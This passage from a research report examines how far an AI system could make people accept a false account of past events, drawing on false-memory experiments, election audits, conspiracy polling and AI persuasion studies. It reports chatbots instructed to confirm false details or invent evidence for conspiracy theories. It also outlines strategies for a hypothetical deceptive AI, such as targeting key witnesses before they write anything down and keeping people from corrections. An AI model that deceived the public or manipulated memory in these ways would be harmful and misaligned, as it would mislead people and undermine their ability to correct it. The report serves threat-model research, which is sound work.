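Election disputes are a closer test of whether recounting physical evidence can change minds, because the evidence is recent and officials can examine all of it. In the November 2020 presidential election, Georgia's first machine count put Joe Biden 0.3% ahead of Donald Trump. The state then carried out a risk-limiting audit, in which officials normally check a random sample of ballots large enough to make it unlikely that they would confirm the wrong winner. A close result requires a larger sample, and Georgia decided to count every ballot by hand.

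Workers in all 159 of Georgia's counties counted about five million ballots by hand in nine days. The Georgia Secretary of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) gives Biden 2,475,141 votes and Trump 2,462,857, a lead of 12,284. The margin differed from the machine count's margin by about 0.01% of the votes statewide, and by no more than 0.73% in any county. Ordinary human error usually produces larger differences. Biden's lead had been about 14,000 before four counties found ballots they had failed to count, Michigan Public (2020) reported. The Carter Center (2021), a non-profit that monitors elections, sent observers.

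The Trump campaign rejected the result. According to NTD, it objected that officials hadn't matched voters' signatures during the hand count. The count couldn't test this, because officials check the signature on the envelope of a postal vote, then separate the envelope from the ballot to keep the vote secret. A hand count can show how many ballots name each candidate, but not whether every voter was eligible. As with a timestamp, doubters could accept the result of the check and doubt the next step instead.

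No pollster seems to have asked Georgians the same question before and after the count, so the count's effect on their beliefs is unknown. Roughly three in ten Americans kept telling pollsters for years that Biden had won through fraud.

In an experiment reported in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues described audits to 2,000 Americans and varied the details. Unless an audit revealed exceptionally large errors, its findings mattered much less to people's confidence than how officials had conducted it, including who was in charge. If this holds outside the experiment, someone who wanted voters to reject a recount would do better to attack the people conducting it than to dispute its results.

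*Visual Audit Summaries Boost Election Confidence* describes another experiment, in which some participants saw a visual summary of a real audit and others saw a graphic about recycling. The audit summaries increased confidence in elections where the audit took place, but not elsewhere, so a person reassured about Georgia might remain just as suspicious about Pennsylvania. Case, Atkeson and colleagues point out in *Election Transparency* that the audit reports voters get are often either dense with data or nearly empty, so experiments with clear summaries may overstate how much real reports increase confidence.

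In an experiment after the 2018 midterm elections, Lyons, Nyhan and Reifler found that reading unsubstantiated claims of voter fraud reduced people's confidence in elections, mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump. Corrections from mainstream sources didn't measurably restore their confidence.

Trust in official information can change quickly when a different party takes power. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41% (AP-NORC, 2026). The agencies' methods probably did not change enough to explain both shifts. In the same survey, 32% of adults had little or no trust in government certification of the results of the 2026 midterm elections.

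### How common denial is

Most people accept well-evidenced events most of the time. The Moon landings are a good example because pollsters have asked about them for decades. Gallup asked Americans in 1999, and YouGov asked 52 years after the first landing. Lee's *Half of Russians Do Not Believe in US Apollo 11 Moon Landing* reports that a Russian state pollster asked a similar question in 2020.

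The table also includes an event from 25 April 2026, when a gunman allegedly tried to storm a Washington dinner that Trump was attending. Fox News' *30% think recent Trump assassination attempt was staged* reports what voters thought about it three weeks later.

| Claim | Who answered | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| The Holocaust is a myth | Americans under 30, 2024 (Pew Research Center) | 3% |
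| The Moon landing was faked | Americans, 1999 (Gallup) | 6% |
| The Moon landing was faked | Americans, 2021 (YouGov) | 12% |
| The Moon landing was faked | Russians, 2020 (Lee) | 49% |
| The April 2026 attack on Trump was staged | American voters, May 2026 (Fox News) | 30% |

The Independent's *More Americans believe the moon landing was faked* (2026) also gives a recent American figure of 12%. Reading the two American Moon figures in the table as a doubling would be risky, because the pollsters used different methods and YouGov counted people who thought the landing was "probably" faked. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, got a much higher figure of 36% among Republicans, according to NASA Watch's *Where the Moon landing hoaxers/deniers rank amongst the other conspiracy things*. Given Pew's result on the Holocaust, a figure so far from the others needs confirmation from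 a random sample.

The Russian figure is harder to dismiss. It comes from a telephone survey of 1,600 adults, only 31% of whom thought the landing was real. The Soviet government had strong reason to expose an American hoax, and its scientists could compare the American samples with their own lunar soil. Shulika's (2026) commentary on Russian disbelief, *Почему так много россиян не верят, что американцы были на Луне?*, notes that Soviet propaganda never disputed the landings. It traces the later disbelief partly to a mock documentary in which Stanley Kubrick's widow appeared to say that her husband had filmed the landings in a studio. Russian journalists reported this as news, although the credits identified it as a joke.

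Resentment of the United States is a likely reason for this, though the poll didn't test it. Censorship can't be the reason, since Russians in 2020 could read about the Moon landings online. Motive also seems to have affected the American answers, as 49% of Democrats thought the attack on Trump was staged, compared with 10% of Republicans. But three weeks after the event, most of those voters had only news reports to go on, and some may change their minds as evidence comes out in court.

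The contrast with Katyn suggests that people's desire to believe a story can matter more than control of information. Soviet censors had great power over what Poles could publish, but they were asking Poles to excuse the people who had killed their relatives. Half of Russians accepted the claim that the Moon landings were faked, though no government had forced it on them. An AI promoting a false history would probably find it easiest to start with people who already wanted it to be true.

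These cases are a biased sample, because historians know only about those in which the truth came out or never disappeared. If a society had completely accepted a false account and lost or ignored every record against it, that case would be missing from this list.

Of the relevant cases, Russian disbelief in the Moon landings comes closest to the middle version of the argument, in which most people reject the evidence, though it doesn't support the strong version. Boris Chertok and Konstantin Feoktistov, two leading engineers of the Soviet space programme, publicly defended the landings, but their expertise and their record of competing with NASA didn't convince the public.

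## How false memories of events are formed

Few of the people who doubted the Moon landings or blamed the Germans for Katyn had seen these events themselves. An eyewitness can compare a false account with what she remembers, so she seems better protected as long as her memory doesn't change. If she acquires a false memory, a sincere recollection of something that did not happen or happened differently, she may become a witness for the false account.

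### Memory as reconstruction

In 1932 the psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued that people rebuild a memory when they recall it, using what they know and expect as well as what they saw. A woman who remembers a street protest may have seen the banners but filled in the line of police from other protests she watched on television.

She also has to judge where each part of the memory came from, which psychologists call source monitoring. *Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023) explains that people rely on clues such as how vivid, detailed and plausible a mental image is. These judgements are usually right, but something she read or imagined can become vivid enough to feel like something she saw. This could make a false memory harder to correct than a false belief. Someone who knows that a claim came from a chatbot can drop it when she learns that the chatbot lied. If she thinks she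 saw the event herself, she has no reason to connect it with the chatbot.

The standard experiment has three steps:

1. Participants witness an event, often in a short film.
2. Some of them then meet a false detail, for example in a question or a written report.
3. Everyone answers questions about the original event. If the misled participants report the false detail more often than the others, the difference is called the misinformation effect.

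In 1974 the American psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car accident. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and asked others the same question with "smashed into" instead of "hit". A week later, 7 of the 50 students in the "hit" group and 16 of the 50 in the "smashed into" group said they had seen broken glass, though the film showed none.

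Loftus later tried to plant memories of whole events. In the "Lost in the Mall" experiment of 1995, participants read about incidents from their childhood. Relatives had supplied the true ones and helped to invent one in which the participant got lost in a shopping centre. A quarter of participants came to remember the invented incident, and a larger replication in 2023 reported 35%. But when other researchers re-analysed the replication, they found that nobody had formed a fully false memory, according to Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought*. Many participants had described something that really happened to them, or had strongly doubted the invented details. The disagreement matters in court, where lawyers for the film producer Harvey Weinstein cited the idea that false memories are easy to create when they questioned several women's allegations, according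 to *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025).

### Doctored photographs and invented news

In *Changing History*, Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) studied memories of public events by showing Italian participants either genuine or doctored photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest in Beijing and a 2003 protest in Rome against the Iraq war. The study had 299 participants, according to UC Irvine's *Researchers find memory can be manipulated by photos* (2007). Those who saw the doctored Beijing picture estimated a larger number of protesters. Those who saw the doctored Rome picture recalled more violence, damage and injuries, and were less inclined to join future protests.

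It isn't clear that the Beijing picture changed anyone's memory. A study guide, *Sacchi et al. (2007) Changing history*, describes a sample of 187 students with an average age of 22. Most would have been small children in 1989, so they probably knew the protest only from pictures and lessons. They may simply have estimated the size of the crowd from the new picture.

In *False memories of fabricated political events* (2013), Frenda, Knowles and colleagues studied memories of news that most participants could have followed as adults. In 2010, each of 5,269 readers of the online magazine Slate saw captioned photographs of three real political events and one fabricated event, drawn from a set of five. Half of the participants said they remembered the fabricated event, and 27% of all participants said they remembered seeing it.

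| Fabricated event | What really happened | Share who remembered it |
|---|---|---|
| Hillary Clinton ran an advertisement linking Barack Obama to a controversial pastor | Republicans ran one | 68% |
| Dick Cheney rebuked John Edwards in a debate for mentioning Cheney's lesbian daughter | The moderator raised the subject, and Cheney thanked Edwards for his kind words | 65% |
| Obama shook hands with Iran's president | There is no record that they ever met | 47% |
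| Senator Joseph Lieberman voted to convict Bill Clinton | He voted not guilty | 40% |
| George W. Bush entertained a baseball star at his ranch during Hurricane Katrina | Bush was at the White House, and the player never visited the ranch | 31% |

The two highest rates were for invented events that changed a detail of a real one. A participant who "remembered" Clinton's advertisement may have seen the Republican one and forgotten who made it.

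Some participants may have been guessing. Those who remembered more of the real events were more likely to remember the fabricated one, perhaps because they tended to say yes to anything plausible. The experiment had no group for measuring how often people do this. Frenda and colleagues later told participants that one of the four events was false and asked them to identify it. Of those who had claimed to remember the fabricated event, 53% chose correctly, about twice the rate expected by chance, so many of them can't have held the memory firmly. The other 47%, about a quarter of all participants, still thought it was real and picked a genuine event.

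Politics affected two of the five results. The odds of remembering the story about Bush's ranch were about three times as high for liberals as for conservatives, while conservatives had nearly twice the odds of remembering seeing Obama's handshake. An experiment about Ireland's abortion referendum, with 3,140 participants, found a similar pattern, according to Neuroscience News' *Fake news can lead to false memories*. Almost half of the participants remembered at least one of two fabricated stories, and voters on each side were more likely to remember a scandal about the other. Warning participants about possible misinformation reduced the rate only slightly.

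People don't seem to need realistic video to form a false memory of an event. Murphy and colleagues told 436 people about six film remakes each, two of which didn't exist, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. Participants read a short description of each film and watched a clip for three of them. The clips for the fake remakes were deepfakes. On average, 49% of participants remembered a fake remake. For *Captain Marvel*, the rate was 75% with a deepfake and 70% with text alone, while for *The Matrix* it was 39% with a deepfake and 45% with text alone. The difference between deepfake and text was not statistically significant for any of the four fake remakes used in the study.

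The 49% is a generous count because it includes people who said only that they had heard of the remake. After Murphy and colleagues told participants that some of the films might be invented, the participants rated how likely each film was to be real on a scale from 0 to 100. The fake films averaged 30 and the real ones 66.

Text may work as well as video because readers have to picture the event themselves and can later mistake that picture for a memory. Murphy and colleagues cite an experiment about a childhood balloon ride that never happened. Of the people who read a misleading account, 80% formed a false memory, compared with 50% of those who saw a doctored photograph. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review that Murphy co-wrote, found only one other study of deepfakes and memory, also by Murphy, and deepfakes did no better than text in that study either. Neither deepfake study tested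 participants again later, so a delayed effect remains possible.

### Chatbots and AI-edited pictures

Unlike a photograph, a chatbot can respond when a witness hesitates. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this with 200 people in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*. The participants watched a silent film of an armed robbery and were split into four groups of 50. The control group went straight to the memory test. The others first answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. For example, one question mentioned the robbers' car, although the robbers had arrived on foot.

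One group answered these questions on a written form, and another answered a chatbot that only read them out. The last group talked to a GPT-4 chatbot that commented on each answer. The researchers had instructed it to confirm the false details and to tell anyone who disagreed that the evidence was against them.

| Group | False answers on the same day | False answers a week later |
|---|---|---|
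| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of answers about the five false details, so 36.4% is not the share of people who were misled. On the first day, the gap between the written form and the scripted chatbot was small enough to be due to chance. The chat format may therefore matter less than having the falsehood confirmed. A human interviewer who confirmed it might have the same effect, but the experiment didn't include one.

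Chan and colleagues emphasise that the false memories from the GPT-4 chatbot lasted for a week. But errors in the control group nearly doubled over that week, possibly because the first memory test had mentioned the false details. The gap between the chatbot and control groups therefore shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16.

The paper also reports that the chatbot roughly doubled people's confidence in their false memories, but the scoring makes this hard to interpret. Confidence in each false memory was scored from 1 to 3, yet the control group averaged less than 0.5. The average must therefore include zeros for people with no false memories, so it would rise if more people had false memories, even if nobody felt more certain.

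Some of the false answers may also reflect obedience. One participant told the chatbot that they weren't sure any of the robbers had a tattoo. It replied that this didn't match its records, and the participant later reported having seen one. Perhaps the participant had come to remember a tattoo, or just deferred to what they had been told was a police system. People sometimes testify to things they haven't seen. In a 2010 experiment that Murphy and colleagues describe, some participants saw a doctored video of another participant cheating. They were three times as likely to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating as people who had only heard that a video existed.

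For *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested pictures on another 200 people. Participants looked at 24 photographs, played a computer game for two minutes and then saw a second set. Depending on their group, they saw the same photographs, AI-edited versions, AI-generated videos of the originals, or AI-generated videos of the edited versions. The edits changed half of the pictures, for instance by adding a military vehicle or altering a woman's expression.

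Participants then answered questions about the originals. For the 12 pictures chosen for editing, the control group, who had seen the same photographs twice, gave false answers 18.9% of the time. The figure was 31.4% for those who saw the edited pictures and 38.7% for those who saw videos of the edited pictures. Both were significantly higher than the control group's, but the paper doesn't report a significant difference between the two. The second set carried a label saying that AI had enhanced the images. The label didn't prevent the errors, and without an unlabelled group it's unclear whether it reduced them. The experiment took one session, so participants may only have confused two similar pictures seen minutes apart.

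Both studies are early results from overlapping teams at MIT. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 180 people, found that discussing an article with a misleading chatbot caused more false recollections than reading a misleading summary of it. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, this study tested memory immediately and gave participants only one source, whereas people normally learn about events from several.

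*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, extended this work to a longer delay. The 432 participants received an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident, then an AI-generated police report 24 hours later. Errors in the report impaired their memory of the incident, but asking them to look for errors or showing them genuine body-camera footage largely protected them. However, these participants had no particular reason to distrust the footage.

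Chatbots can also strengthen accurate memories. Dando and Adam report in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* that witnesses remembered more in later interviews if a chatbot had collected an early account from them.

None of these experiments replaced anyone's memory of a major event. The GPT-4 chatbot planted each detail about 36% of the time. If people accepted each of the five details independently, fewer than 1% would accept all five (0.364<sup>5</sup> is about 0.006). The true figure is probably higher, because someone who accepts one detail may find the next more plausible. An AI could also keep trying for months, while these conversations lasted 10 to 20 minutes. But a false history of a war would need far more than five details, and many of them would contradict things people remember well.

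Memory is a more realistic target when a dispute depends on one detail that only a few people saw, such as who fired first in a border clash. Changing the memories of a million people who lived through a siege would be much harder.

### How people's memories converge

An AI might not have to talk to every witness, because people also change each other's memories. In 2003 Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan showed pairs of people films of the same event shot from different angles, so each person saw details their partner could not. The participants believed they had watched the same film. After the pairs discussed the event, 71% of participants reported at least one detail they could only have learned from their partner.

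Some of them may have trusted their partner's memory more than their own, or repeated the detail to avoid an argument. Others may have forgotten where the detail came from. Either way, an investigator who interviewed the two partners separately would have found that they agreed. Conversation also affects what people forget. When a group keeps retelling some parts of an event, its members find it harder to recall related parts that nobody mentions, and their memories become more alike.

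Chan and colleagues cite a study in which a social robot gave people wrong information before a memory test and influenced them about as much as a human partner did.

Agreement between witnesses is weaker evidence when the same source has influenced their memories. If three witnesses each had an independent 1 in 10 chance of making the same mistake, the chance of all three making it would be 1 in 1,000. If they had all talked to the same confident friend or the same chatbot, that chance could be close to 1 in 10.

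People's memories can also converge on the truth. William Hirst and colleagues questioned Americans shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and again over the next ten years. When people misremembered public facts about the attacks, they tended to correct themselves later, and those who had followed the news and discussed the attacks more remembered these facts more accurately. But people tended to repeat mistakes about their own experiences, such as where they were when they heard about the attacks, which news reports could not correct. An AI trying to change what people remembered of such an event would therefore have to compete with accurate coverage for years, or control what people read and heard.

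### When the last witnesses die

Eventually, no one who witnessed an event is left to describe it. The Egyptologist Jan Assmann estimates that memories passed on in everyday conversation last about 80 to 100 years. After that, a society relies on schoolbooks, museums, ceremonies and archives to remember the event. The last known veteran of the First World War, Florence Green, died in 2012, so almost everyone now knows that war at second hand.

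Long before the last witness to an event dies, most people know about it only secondhand. Anyone who was at least five years old at the first Moon landing is now at least 62, and younger people know about it from lessons, films and relatives. If they came to believe it was faked, they wouldn't have a false memory, because they have no memory of it to change. To mislead people about older events, an AI would need to change only their beliefs and the sources they learn from.

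When people are taught about an event instead of remembering it, there is one less obstacle to a false account. In Poland, relatives of the men killed at Katyn knew when the men's letters had stopped, and could tell their children something different from the official version. A family's story may also be wrong, but families don't all make the same mistake, whereas an error in a national textbook reaches a whole generation.

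Records made during the witnesses' lifetimes can limit the damage. Later suggestion can't alter a diary entry from the day of the event, although it can affect how people interpret the entry. An interview recorded fifty years later preserves whatever errors the witness had picked up by then. An AI trying to make a false account last might therefore target the few witnesses whose testimony historians and textbook writers would use, before those witnesses had written anything down.

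## How far AI systems can move beliefs about past events

Experiments on conspiracy theories give the most direct evidence of how easily an AI could change people's beliefs about events they didn't witness. Many conspiracy theories are false accounts of past events, such as the claim that the US government carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for and against such theories in four experiments with 3,996 American adults.

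### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only those whose rating fell between 25 and 75 went on to discuss the theory with a chatbot, which they knew was an AI. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. Most people sent four or five messages before rating the theory again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a chatbot arguing for a theory was nearly always promoting a falsehood.

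In the first experiment, the chatbot was a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and it was allowed to invent evidence. Average belief in the theory started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference between the sizes of these two effects could easily be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects in the second experiment, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Its safeguards made little difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

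Large shifts towards rejecting a theory were more common than large shifts towards accepting one, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards rejecting it, while 7% of those who heard the case for it moved that far towards accepting it. The chatbot could persuade many people that a false theory might have some truth to it, but it seldom made them certain. An AI would probably need to make people certain of a false account for them to keep rejecting genuine records.

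Being misled didn't make people warier of AI. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose whether the chatbot argued for or against the theory, and it rose more among people who heard the case for it. They also rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger and its manner as less adversarial, perhaps because it agreed with something they already partly believed. However, a pooled analysis of all four experiments found higher ratings for the chatbots that argued against the theory, so the first experiment's ratings may not be reliable.

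Before leaving, everyone who had heard the case for a theory read a notice that the AI might have lied. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to almost six points below its starting level. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave the same correction to people who had heard the AI argue against a theory. It did not undo the effect of those arguments, so the correction wasn't simply reversing whatever people had heard last.

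These corrections count against the premise that people would mostly reject genuine records once an AI had convinced them of something false. But the conditions were very favourable. The corrections came within minutes, after the researchers had admitted the deception, and the second chatbot could address the exact lies each person had heard, which an archive can't do. Because the false beliefs were corrected so soon, nobody knows how long they would otherwise have lasted.

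It is hard to say whether theories about past events behave differently from other theories. The researchers sorted about half of the theories into 18 topics, including the Moon landings and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. For each topic, they compared belief change in people who had heard the case for the theory with belief change in people who had heard the case against it. The gap ranged from 18.3 points for an alleged cover-up at Area 51, a US military base that features in many stories about aliens, to 38.7 points for the theory that 11 September was an "inside job". Each figure combines movement in both directions, so it doesn't show whether it was easier to increase people's belief in the theory or to reduce it. But the result for 11 September suggests that undecided people can change their minds about an event even when it is extensively documented.

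In an earlier study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo spent about eight minutes arguing against a conspiracy theory that each participant already believed. Belief fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later. Both findings still hold in the corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in September 2026, where the main analyses cover 2,044 people.

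The chatbot weakened even strongly held beliefs. According to the original figures, belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 US election fell by 10.6 points more than in a control group that discussed something else. Among people who rated their theory as extremely important to their worldview, the effect was 5.8 points. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the chatbot's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The study therefore shows that true evidence can weaken an entrenched false belief, but nobody has shown that false evidence can weaken an entrenched true one.

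### Truth-only instructions and refusals

In the third experiment of 2026, researchers tested a simple safeguard by telling ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Its arguments against a theory lowered belief by 11.0 points, about as much as before, but its arguments for one raised belief by only 4.6 points, roughly a third of the earlier effect.

Part of the drop came from the chatbot failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Often it began by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these cases fell by 14.4 points on average. When it did argue for the theory, it was still about 64% as effective as it had been without the instruction.

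It managed this by paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, a chatbot can truthfully say that a third tower collapsed on 11 September although no plane had hit it, without mentioning that the building had burned for hours. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find no errors.

Accurate accounts of history can also shift opinions without any argument. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,912 people read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's summaries. Others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which had been asked to give some of them a liberal or conservative slant. On a five-point scale of opinion about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate,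 readers of the liberal version averaged 3.67, readers of Wikipedia 3.47 and readers of the conservative version 3.36. The summaries GPT-4o hadn't been asked to slant also moved opinion, by 0.1 points. These shifts are small, and the experiment didn't measure what people believed had happened.

In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested four newer models, again allowing them to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to promote a theory.

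| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |

The first three models moved belief considerably further than GPT-4o had. When told to argue against a theory, they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points. Claude raised belief the most of the three while making the fewest false claims. This suggests that making more false claims didn't help, although three models are too few to establish a pattern.

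GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6%. A capable model can therefore have effective safeguards against this kind of use, but the other three developers' models didn't have them.

Such safeguards mainly protect against people who want to misuse a model. They offer less protection against the threat this report considers, because an AI trying to make people believe a false history would have no reason to follow an instruction to be truthful. They would still help if people also consulted other AI systems that had them.

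### What people were willing to say in public

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to publish it. Among participants who heard the case against their theory, the share who would probably publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.

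Hearing the case for the theory had much less effect. The share willing to publish a supporting post rose by about nine points after a conversation with Claude or Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. Gemini produced no measurable change, and GPT-5.2 reduced the share by 21 points. People may hesitate to post something that could be false because they worry about their reputation.

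If people behave this way outside an experiment, a false account will spread slowly by word of mouth, so an AI would have to convince most people itself. But it could also help the AI if people don't mention their new belief, because their friends can't correct a belief they don't know about.

### Contests with expert persuaders

Most participants in these experiments had probably never discussed their theory with a skilled human advocate, so the results don't show how AI compares with one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the two in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, the persuader tried to increase support for a British policy. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinion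 on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the policies, had been paid to research them for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

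The AI normally answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence. AI can therefore affect what people do as well as what they say they think, at least when the stakes are small.

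### Why the amount of information matters

The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it made more claims. At full speed it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

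Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Each claim might persuade people a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Their data don't show which of these explanations are right. Slowing the AI changed the length and pace of its messages as well as the number of claims, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the claims.

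Participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. A conversation may contain dozens of claims, and few people have time to check any of them.

Earlier work had pointed to information as the main factor. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques psychologists had recommended did less well than facts and evidence, and appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal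 information about the listener added less than half a point.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When told to concentrate on facts, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, down from 78% with other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate. But telling one model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive. The errors therefore look like a by-product of making so many claims, perhaps because the model runs out of good evidence.

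An AI promoting a false history would have less good evidence to draw on. These results suggest that this would be only a small disadvantage within a single conversation, because the AI could make up evidence that the listener wouldn't recognise as false.

### Extrapolating to a far more capable AI

AI systems seem to be getting more persuasive gradually. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Differences in later training mattered more, since two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also made a model small enough to run on a laptop as persuasive as the older version by having a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. Persuasive AI may therefore become widely available faster than the most persuasive models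 improve.

Reading speed could also limit progress. In the 2026 contests, the AI typically sent about 1,800 words, which would take seven or eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute, or about half of the typical 14-minute conversation. The AI therefore couldn't do much more than double its output without people skipping some of it. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points, and if this trend continued, another doubling would add two or three. A much more capable AI might find better arguments instead of sending more of them, but experiments on present systems can't show how much that would help.

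A larger uncertainty is whether AI can change the minds of people who already feel sure of the truth. The 2026 experiments on conspiracy theories excluded them. Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much harder they might be to convince. If we treat the ratings as probabilities, a rise from 55 to 69 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. For someone who is 99% sure of the true account, the same ratio would raise the probability of the false one from 1% to only 1.8%. Reaching even odds would take a ratio of 99, or about eight such conversations if each had the same effect.

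The figure of eight conversations assumes that each is as convincing as the first and that the effect doesn't fade in between. But repeating an argument doesn't provide new evidence, and someone who is sure of the truth usually has reasons that she can use to test what the AI tells her. People's ratings also aren't exact probabilities, so the calculation shows only that little can be inferred about anyone else from a shift of 14 points among undecided people.

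The AI's persuasive effect also fades substantially. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 work, about 40% of the effect remained after one month. An AI could compensate by talking to people regularly. If each monthly conversation added 12 points and 40% of the total survived to the next month, the effect would eventually be 8 points just before each conversation and 20 just after it. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations add up like this.

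People would also have to keep engaging with the AI's arguments. Participants in these experiments had volunteered for online research and were paid. Outside a survey, most people have little interest in a quarter of an hour of dense argument about policy or history. However, an AI they already use every day could include the false account in its answers to ordinary questions, so they may not need to seek out an argument. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, but frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

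The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier gives a more general reason for doubt in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), where he argues that people are much less gullible than most of us suppose. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, consider who is telling them, and expect good arguments before they change their minds about something important. Mass persuasion therefore usually fails unless it tells people what they are already inclined to believe. Nazi radio propaganda, for example, increased antisemitism mainly in places where it was already common. Mercier adds that people often profess false beliefs without acting on them. Many Americans said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring. One went there with a rifle, but hardly any of the others did more than post a bad review.

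The experiments support part of this view. The people whose beliefs shifted were already undecided, most of the effect on policy opinions faded, and people were reluctant to repeat a false theory in public. But the experiments also reveal a weakness in the defences Mercier describes. Good judgement about arguments doesn't help much if the listener can't tell that the evidence in them is invented. Comparing a claim with existing beliefs works only for people who know something about the subject.

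To overcome strong, shared knowledge, an AI would have to do several things that no experiment has demonstrated. It would have to persuade people who were confident of the truth, and keep doing so for months or years. It would also have to keep them away from convincing corrections, or make them distrust the people who offered them. And it would have to change many people's minds at about the same time, because otherwise relatives, teachers and colleagues who still knew the truth would keep correcting the people it had convinced.

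However, much of the past isn't firmly and widely known. Most people have no firm opinion about who fired first in a distant border clash, and few know anyone who does. They are much more like the undecided participants in these experiments than like someone who is sure the Holocaust happened, so an AI could probably shift their beliefs with existing methods.

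## How fabricated corroboration could change a society's account of an event

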